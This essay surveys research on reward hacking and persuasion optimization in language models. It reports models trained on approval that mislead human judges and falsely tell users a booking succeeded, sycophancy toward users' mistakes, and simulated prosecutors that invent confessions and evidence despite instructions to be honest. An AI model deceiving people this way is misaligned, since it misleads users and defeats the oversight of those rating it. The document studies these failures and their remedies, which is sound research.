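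### Picking the best-rated of 100 arguments

Suppose a model writes 100 arguments about Ana's promise and a developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Assume that

rating = soundness + appeal

"Soundness" here means how close an argument comes to being sound, since strictly an argument is either sound or not. False premises and gaps in the inference count against it. Suppose also that soundness and appeal each follow a bell curve with an average of zero. We can choose units in which the standard deviation of soundness is 1. Let a be the standard deviation of appeal and ρ the correlation between the two.

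The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. How much of the winner's high rating comes from soundness depends on how closely soundness and rating move together:

expected soundness of the winner = 2.51 × (1 + ρa) / √(1 + a² + 2ρa)

The term 1 + ρa is the covariance of soundness with the rating, and the square root is the standard deviation of the ratings. If appeal varies as much as soundness and the two are unrelated, then a = 1 and ρ = 0, so the covariance is 1 and the standard deviation is √2 (about 1.41). The winner's expected soundness is then 2.51 / 1.41, or about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for two less favourable cases.

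| Spread of appeal (a) | Correlation (ρ) | Covariance | Spread of ratings | Winner's soundness | Winner's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | +0.8 | +7.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.5 | +7.1 |

When appeal varies three times as much as soundness and the two are uncorrelated, the top-rated argument is still sounder on average than one picked at random, but nine tenths of its rating comes from appeal. If the more appealing arguments tend to be less sound, choosing the top-rated one can be worse than picking at random. This happens when 1 + ρa is negative, where ρ is the correlation between appeal and soundness and a is the spread of appeal relative to that of soundness. With a = 3, any correlation below about −0.33 is enough. With equal spreads, choosing the top-rated argument can't lower soundness.

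A negative correlation is plausible because qualifications and replies to objections can make an argument both sounder and duller. However, the spread of 3 and the correlation of −0.5 are illustrative values rather than measured ones.

The model is too simple in several ways. Soundness and appeal may not add up, since a rater who notices an invalid step may reject the whole argument however well it reads. The developer also picks from a fixed pool of arguments, whereas reinforcement learning can produce arguments unlike any in the pool. And in the model, the winner's soundness is always proportional to the 2.51. Picking the best of 10,000 arguments would raise that number to about 3.85, which would enlarge a gain or a loss but never turn a gain into a loss. In experiments, however, optimizing against a reward model often helps at first and then does harm.

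### Where a reward model stops being a good guide

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this reversal at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these trained reward models and scored the results with the original one, treating its score as the true reward.

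When they picked the best of n answers, the true reward followed the formula

true reward = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain disappears, so the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d inside the bracket. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

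They also explain why random error can't cause the fall. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves, a higher score always means a higher true reward on average, as in the first two rows of the table. They suspect the fall comes from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, it might give ever higher scores to longer answers, even after extra length stops helping.

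More training data and larger reward models reduced the problem. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point, as InstructGPT's training did, didn't measurably improve the true reward it reached at a given distance from that point. The penalty had an effect like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its experiments used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward.

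Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. They compare optimizing a reward to choosing among random draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, which is close to the calculation above.

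All three studies used a model as the true judge, so they measure the gap between a reward model and its rater, not the gap between the rater and the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the example of raters who choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The second gap matters more for moral arguments, because a reward model that copied the raters' preferences perfectly would still reward appeal if the raters did.

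### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this second gap with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR in 2025), using two tasks with known right answers. In the question-answering task, a model read a question about a passage, picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

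For question answering, the researchers trained a version of Llama 2, a Meta model, against two reward models: a specialised one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and a general one trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Participants in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests.

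They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Answers, specialised reward model | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
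|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs that judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 24.1 percentage points with the specialised reward model, and the share of wrong programs they accepted by 18.3 points. These rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the rise. After training with the specialised reward model, judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

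The judges' comments suggest why. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training and included plausible statistics afterwards. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained one sometimes started with one answer and finished with the other. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

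Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, as opposed to the intended kind, in which researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to deceive. They say their finding is new because their misleading model came from "standard, innocuous practices". Other researchers accepted that claim. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about instability in training, calls the experiment "a compelling affirmative answer" to whether RLHF can cause such problems. It contrasts the general reward model's 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness.

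### What the reward model never received

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the practices were standard. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same answer, always A or always B, about 98% of the time, so they examined the published code to find out why.

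The reward model had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Its scores could therefore reflect how plausible an argument sounded, but not whether it represented the passage accurately. The language model had received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. Without enough information, a model can do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

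Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose during training while correctness fell slightly. They then replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and gave both models the full passage. They also had the model reason before it answered and made the reward model's instructions more realistic. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, compared with around 50% after the original training.

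To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text error but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the model needed the full passage to learn to answer correctly. However, correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the newer model or the new instructions also mattered. They didn't have the computing budget to test those two separately.

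Their rerun also leaves much of the original evidence untested. They hired no judges, so they don't know whether people would find the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing. A model can become more accurate overall and still argue better for the answers it gets wrong. They also didn't rerun training with the specialised reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise, even though that reward model also lacked the passage, both in its own training and in the language model's.

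The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to read. But they didn't rerun this task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result's weakness is that the reward came from two simple tests instead of human ratings. Still, the reward matched the judges' verdicts nearly as well as the judges matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so it was a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reviewer. With only ten judges, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

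To check their training code, Wen and colleagues had trained models directly on correctness. They concluded that the code worked because these models improved and misled judges far less. But this check bypassed the reward model, so it couldn't reveal that the reward model hadn't been given the passage.

### Whether the faults were part of the design

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They compared the experiment to a model organism, which in AI research means a system built with a particular fault so that researchers can study it. They argued that a reward model without the passage simulates a person who has too little time to check a long one, and that developers with small budgets often have to cut off long texts too. They also pointed out that they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and that the people it misled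 were different from the reward model it was trained on. They stood by the word "unintended", but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The last of these points has some force. The judges had the passage and the arguments still fooled them, so whatever the model learned from a reward model that couldn't see the passage also worked on people who could. The judges couldn't read all 3,700 words in three minutes, but they could search for a quotation.

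The defence of the missing text is weaker. The paper presents the training as a normal pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward model worked without the passage. The idea of withholding the text came from earlier experiments on AI debate, in which judges also lacked the full text. But those judges had other help, such as software that marked which quotations really came from the text and, in some versions, an opponent who argued for the other answer. Without that help, a rater has to judge by how convincing the argument sounds. Cutting the text that the language model sees is harder still to defend as a simulation of a busy person, because it prevents the model from finding the right answer.

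So the experiment is poor evidence about what RLHF does when raters can check answers and the model has the information it needs. It may be more informative about moral arguments, because the rerun's good result depended on giving the reward model the passage, and raters have nothing equivalent for a moral premise. The comparison isn't exact, because a person can notice that Ben's phone call on Friday defeats an argument, while the faulty reward model couldn't detect that a quotation was false.

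### Feedback from the people a model is talking to

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, optimizing for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say models in real products have learned to do this from training on user feedback, but they question whether standard RLHF with paid raters has the same effect.

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on approval and disapproval from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to respond badly to news of an error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

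In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. When only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges, it learned to recognise them from background hints that they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and using another model to filter out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

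These results show that such training can teach targeted deception, but not how often it would do so. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The 2% result weakens this objection, since a few real users who reward bad behaviour would be enough to teach the deception.

Researchers usually cite GPT-4o as the real-world case. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an account in which OpenAI blamed such problems on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. This is a company's explanation of its own product rather than a controlled experiment, but OpenAI had access to the training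 data.

Shapira and colleagues also provide the best current evidence about the mechanism. They prove that picking the best of N answers makes a flaw more common exactly when answers with the flaw are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. To see how often this happens, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

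On about 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from a larger set, it agreed with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on the rest. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

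A majority of raters preferring agreement isn't always enough to cause the problem. The reward model learns from the log-odds of each preference, so a few very strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Say that raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, and only 1% of the time in the tenth because the correction there is so much better. The average log-odds are

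0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

which is negative, so the reward slightly favours correction. Raters who mildly enjoy agreement might therefore still train an honest model if they firmly reject it when it matters.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people prefer replies that match their own mistakes. This would explain why the clearest cases come from user feedback, but they haven't tested it. Researchers could test it by having people rate replies to their own prompts and to other people's, training a reward model on each set of ratings, and comparing how often each one scores agreement higher.

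## Training a model to win over a juror in simulated trials

Wen and colleagues' critics objected that the reward model had never received the passage it needed to check an answer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a prosecutor with a complete case file, and rewarded it for convincing a juror who, by design, couldn't see the file. Because the file is fixed, the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had invented something, which is much harder in an open debate about politics or ethics.

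### The file, the prosecutor and the juror

The cases come from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each of the 1,221 cases has a short description and a numbered list of evidence. In one, two men, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge, invited a sailor called Charles Henley home for supper and then stood trial for the theft of his bag of clothes. According to the file, a constable found the clothes under a bed in a back room, and both men had denied seeing the bag. Ackerman's wife said she had carried the bag into the front room and didn't know how it got into the back one.

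Two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to choose and frame the evidence to make a conviction as likely as possible, and to be honest. The prosecutor addressed the juror three times, with no reply from a defence lawyer, and after each speech the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The researchers warned the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but assured it that any evidence presented was true.

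The reward for each trial was

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score is a small bonus for setting out the reasoning and the speech correctly. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A stubborn juror, which had instructions to change its mind reluctantly and to discount mere rhetoric, started at 0.1. The prosecutor could therefore gain at most 0.5 from a neutral juror and 0.9 from a stubborn one. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the speech was accurate. It is training on belief shift, with a model in place of a human reader.

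### What the reward encouraged

Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases for 100 steps and tested them on the other 100. Against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. This juror started at 0.1, so its average final belief after training was 0.96, which is possible only if it ended at 0.5 or below in no more than about 8% of trials. The trained prosecutors won almost every case, whether the file was strong or weak.

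When facing the stubborn juror, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after. In the Ackerman case, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45% after the first speech. In the second speech, the trained prosecutor cited a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and a surveillance video from the pub, timed at 8:17 p.m. The file contains neither, and the Old Bailey records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. In a forgery trial, the larger prosecutor had already brought the juror to 92%, so it could gain at most another 8 percentage points. It still invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a confession under oath.

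The trained prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what to believe, for example that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Nearly every trial with the stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% with the neutral one. The stubborn juror asked for decisive proof but couldn't check it, so prosecutors could easily satisfy the request by inventing proof. Strict raters who can't check an argument's premises could likewise encourage a model to invent them.

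After their courtroom training, both prosecutors also invented substantially more in two settings that played no part in it. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change their diet or exercise. The larger prosecutor more than doubled its count. El and Zou (2025) had found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* when they optimized models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They reported 6.3% more sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, and 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation. The pattern appeared even when they explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

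Fabrication wasn't the only thing that paid. Wei and colleagues had another model check 8,800 trials for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned because they distort the facts or coerce the listener. Some cases are easier to prove than others, and some prosecutors and instructions are more persuasive in general. To allow for this, they computed

adjusted belief = final belief − average effect of the set-up − average effect of the case

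and adjusted the record of which strategies each trial contained in the same way. They then correlated the two. Misrepresenting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and fabricating evidence had some of the strongest links with a larger belief shift. But logical appeal also had a positive link, as did anchoring, which means giving the listener an early reference point. An honest prosecutor could have earned reward too. Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of strategy, so training favours whichever is easiest to find.

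This is weaker support for good reasoning than it seems. The definition of logical appeal covers any use of "logic, reasoning, logical format", and the checking model recorded only whether a speech used the strategy, so an invalid argument presented in a logical format would count.

### Lying or failing to notice

When a model acting as prosecutor invents a confession, it may recognise that the file contains none, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or it may have lost track of what the file contains, which they call hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from before training, halfway through and at the end, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true.

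The researchers asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the first, the model saw the case description and the evidence list and judged the claim without playing a role. In the second, the researchers replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, and the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. In one case, from 1804, Francis Smith was charged with murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where rumours of a ghost had alarmed the neighbourhood. The model had to say whether it was true that nobody had reported a phantom that night.

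Fabrications from later in training were easier for every version of the model to recognise. But when judging the same fabrications, later versions accepted more of them as true. The model also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is deception and some is hallucination.

The evidence for hallucination has two weaknesses. All the claims in this test were fabricated, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" about its own case would have produced the same results. And a prosecutor that calls its invention true when a judge asks may be keeping up the lie, so the direct question is the better test. If hallucination does explain part of the result, the training can produce sophistry in a model that doesn't detect its own false premises, and asking the model whether it is being honest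 would not reveal them.

### Guidance, examples, penalties and detection

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the misconduct while keeping the prosecutor persuasive. The simplest remedy, guidance, was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. The second was to fine-tune the prosecutor, before reinforcement learning, on 614 trials in which the checking model had found no forbidden strategy. Either the untrained prosecutor or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had argued these trials.

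The third remedy changed the reward:

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

The fourth trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence while it was learning to persuade. The table shows how the number of different forbidden strategies per trial changed against the stubborn juror.

| Remedy | When measured | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
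|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean trials | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalties | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials and penalties | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |
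| Detection training | After 100 steps | Almost none | Almost none |

The first three rows overstate the effect of guidance and examples, which faded once the models were trained on belief shift alone. The prosecutors soon returned to forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In one trial, the prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and noted that it would make no false claims. It then presented an invented letter as a threat by Samuel Harvey, a horse-dealer accused of assaulting an attorney, but the words it quoted were a warning addressed to Harvey.

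Penalties had a more lasting effect because they changed the model's reward, but they led to smaller gains in persuasiveness. Belief shift rose by 27.3% for the smaller prosecutor and 26% for the larger, compared with roughly 75% and 130% without any restraint. Combining penalties with a starting point of GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials raised the gains to 31% and 48.5%. Wei and colleagues judge this combination the best they tried, and say it balances persuasion and good conduct about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models.

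The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts, and the formula may partly explain this. The model loses 0.3 for each kind of forbidden strategy it uses, however often it uses it. If an honest speech would bring the stubborn juror to 0.6, the reward is 0.5. A speech with one invented witness that brings the juror to 0.95 gets a higher reward, 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55. Penalizing each fabricated claim would make the penalty grow with every invented witness, but Wei and colleagues didn't test that.

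Detection training is the most instructive failure. The prosecutors learned to identify fabricated evidence with near-perfect accuracy, using examples balanced so that length and style wouldn't give the answer away, but they kept using forbidden strategies about as often as before. The penalties improved their conduct without significantly improving detection. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that can identify a fallacy when asked will leave fallacies out of arguments that earn a reward.

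### Models in place of the juror and the auditor

The jurors were all models, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real people might respond differently. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with its actual effect on people who read it. All the models agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. They gave more weight than people did to credibility signals and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A model juror with these tendencies might be unusually easy to persuade with an invented forensic examiner.

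Models may also give up correct beliefs too easily, as Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues indicate in the title of a 2026 paper, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 55.9% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. After three rounds of misleading persuasion, it had abandoned 51% of those correct answers, and its accuracy fell to 27.3%. Persuasion towards the right answer worked more often, correcting 85% of its mistakes after three rounds.

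Given these findings, the size of the belief shift in the trials is a poor guide to how much people's beliefs would shift. The direction of the training effect is more certain. When Hackenburg and colleagues optimized models to persuade real people about politics, accuracy also fell, though by much less. Wei and colleagues' remedies gave similar results when they replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different company.

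The Qwen model that played the juror also served as the auditor that counted the forbidden strategies. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them (κ = 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They saw the verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. The 30 trials came from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors trained with penalties. The second group is a useful check because those models might have learned to fool the auditor. But the sample included no prosecutor trained on belief shift alone, the group that produced the count of more than six fabrications.

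### What a case file leaves out of a moral argument

Suppose the juror had to decide whether Ana ought to drive Ben home. The file might record her promise, the concert ticket and Ben's phone call on Friday. If the prosecutor made up a letter in which Ana repeated her promise, the auditor would find no such letter in the file. But the file couldn't show whether a moral premise was true, and neither could web search in the conspiracy experiments.

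The auditor also wouldn't flag a faulty inference. Its instructions define false claims as ones about specific, checkable facts, such as a named person, a document or a date, and exempt conclusions drawn from real evidence, "however unjustified". It would therefore pass the argument that Ana's promise binds her because nobody threatened her. It would also let the prosecutor leave out Ben's phone call, because the prosecutor is free to choose which evidence to reveal and omission isn't one of the 11 forbidden strategies.

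The 31 permitted strategies are also a loose standard for argument. They include compliments, time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and information that confirms what the listener already believes. A penalized prosecutor could use all of them without breaking the rules. Wei and colleagues wanted to rule out lying and bullying, which is reasonable for a persuasive model, but a speech that avoids both may still be a bad argument.

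A developer could extend the penalty to doubtful moral premises by asking an auditor to flag them, but training would then push the model towards arguments that fit the auditor's moral opinions.

### A model that rated its own moral arguments

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on people's ratings of moral arguments and then checked separately whether the arguments became sounder. In the closest experiment, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a model on its own ratings of its moral arguments (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). They expected that a model that argued better would also judge better.

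The dilemmas came from four novels, *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic solver kept a dilemma only if the person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of the 185 candidates passed. The solver could not determine which duty mattered more, such as whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. Google's small Gemma-4 model then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian or utilitarian. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders. Its instructions listed 15 qualities to consider, including whether the premises were acceptable and sufficient, and its overall preference determined the reward.

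The model's ratings were a fair substitute for human ratings, at least on arguments that people had written. The researchers gave the model 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had scored for quality. In the two thirds of pairs where it chose the same argument regardless of order, it picked the one people preferred 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where their preference was strongest. But nobody tested whether people would agree with the model's ratings of its own arguments, which were the ratings it trained on.

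After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because", "although" and "even if" less often. Its answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty, because the penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group, and they all grew together. Losing "although" and "even if" may matter for soundness. In the plain argument about Ana, for example, dropping the exception for reasons of comparable weight would turn a premise that most people accept into a doubtful one. No one checked whether the model's premises got worse in this way, and word counts can't show it.

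De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model's moral judgment instead. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed its answer 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards, and this greater consistency could be a sign of better judgment. But the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five choices fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. That drop is small, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once. The result counts against the hope that rewarding arguments improves judgment. It doesn't show that the arguments became less sound, because choosing the moral of a fable is a different skill from building a sound argument.

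Training barely changed how often the model sided with whoever told the story. It took the narrator's side from both perspectives in 45.3% of everyday conflicts before training and 44% afterwards. For example, it might excuse Ana when she described the missed lift and side with Ben when he described it. The trained model also accepted the user's framing of a question more often, in 7.5% of replies compared with 5.2%. A larger model that rescored the replies also found a rise, though it flagged far more replies overall. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. They haven't yet tested whether the two tendencies grow together during training.

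## Hiding the author and controlling for style when arguments are rated

When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on its own ratings of moral arguments, the arguments became almost 40% longer. Aharoni and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-4's passages, which were longer and more formal, to the students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes this preference to style. A developer could keep the ratings but remove the influence of everything except the argument. Style control means removing differences in wording, length and format, or statistically adjusting for them, when comparing arguments. Blinding means hiding from raters who or what wrote the arguments.

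A developer can hide the author, rewrite both arguments in one plain format, subtract the estimated effect of length from the results, or train a reward model to score content separately from length. All four methods work only to the extent that we can separate what an argument claims from how it is worded.

### Hiding the author

A researcher can blind a comparison by removing names and telltale phrases such as "As an AI", labeling the arguments A and B, and randomizing which one appears first. The instructions shouldn't mention AI, because raters who expect a machine will look for signs of one. To measure how much the author's identity affects ratings, the researcher can show a second group of raters the true author labels and a third group swapped ones.

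In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran this experiment on literary style. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched the intended style.

| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
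|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every column, so the labels caused the differences. Swapping the labels changed the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale that reward models use, by 0.56 for people and 1.44 for the models. A developer who uses a model as the rater therefore has even more reason to hide the author. Queneau's fame doesn't explain the models' bias, which was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

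The evidence on moral reasoning is less direct. The 153 participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. In the most disturbing dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, they agreed more with GPT-3.5's justifications than with the human ones, but they tended to think the justifications they accepted came from people.

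The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. Someone may guess that a machine wrote a justification because they dislike it, so disagreement could have caused the belief as easily as the belief caused the disagreement. Labels also seem to affect ratings more than decisions. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, people rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but gave similar answers after reading either one's advice. Wolff likewise found that AI and human advice influenced moral decisions to a similar extent.

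Raters can often guess whether an AI wrote an argument, even without labels. In the moral Turing test, they identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI was the older version of GPT-3.5 and 71% when it was the newer one. The AI's justifications were longer, had fewer typos and used "I" less. They also tended to repeat the question's wording ("it is appropriate because...") and to use words such as "additionally".

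Suppose a rater adds a bonus b to the score of any argument that they believe a person wrote, and guesses correctly with probability q. A human's argument gets the bonus with probability q and an AI's with probability 1 − q, so the human's average advantage is

qb − (1 − q)b = (2q − 1)b

When raters guess the author correctly 71% of the time, blinding leaves 42% of the bias. At 64% it leaves 28%, and it removes all of the bias only when raters guess no better than chance. These figures probably overstate the remaining bias, since a rater who is guessing should give less weight to the author than one who has read a label. Guessing the author may also be harder now. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), people say they prefer ethical advice from a human but struggle to tell it from an AI's.

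Hiding the author matters less in ordinary RLHF because raters usually compare two outputs from the same model, so they can't favour either one for its author. It matters more when a developer mixes human and AI arguments in the training data. Raters who mark down arguments that sound machine-written could then train a model to make typos and say "I" more often, which would make it sound more human without improving its reasoning.

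### Warm and formal voices

Raters who don't know who wrote an argument still respond to its tone. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 participants in China. Each participant first chatted about personal stress with a bot that was either sympathetic and used emojis or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma in which either lives were at stake or the harm was less serious. The bot gave a scripted answer that either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm.

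Tone alone had little effect on whether the bot seemed capable of moral choice or concern, but tone and stakes together did. Participants tended to trust the warm bot more when the stakes were low. When lives were at stake, they thought the formal bot more capable of moral choice and concern, particularly if it recommended the trade-off. Participants were rating the bot rather than its argument, so the result applies only loosely to ratings of arguments, but it suggests that no single tone is neutral. Rewriting every argument in a formal voice might help utilitarian arguments about life and death more than arguments about broken promises.

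Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people in Malaysia, mostly students, to imagine consulting a chatbot about dilemmas such as abortion. Those who found chatbots more likeable or intelligent also thought them more capable of telling right from wrong. Participants read no advice and the researchers didn't vary the chatbot's tone, so some people may think well of chatbots in general. If so, raters' overall opinion of a speaker could affect how they rate its argument.

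### Rewriting both arguments in one format

A developer can try to remove tone instead of adjusting for it. An editor, usually another model, rewrites each argument under the same instructions: keep every claim and step, use short declarative sentences, drop headings and decoration, and stay within a fixed length. Someone who doesn't know who wrote the argument then compares each rewrite with its original, and raters see only the rewrites. If the editor does this perfectly, the plain and eloquent arguments that Ana ought to drive Ben home come out the same, so raters can't prefer one to the other.

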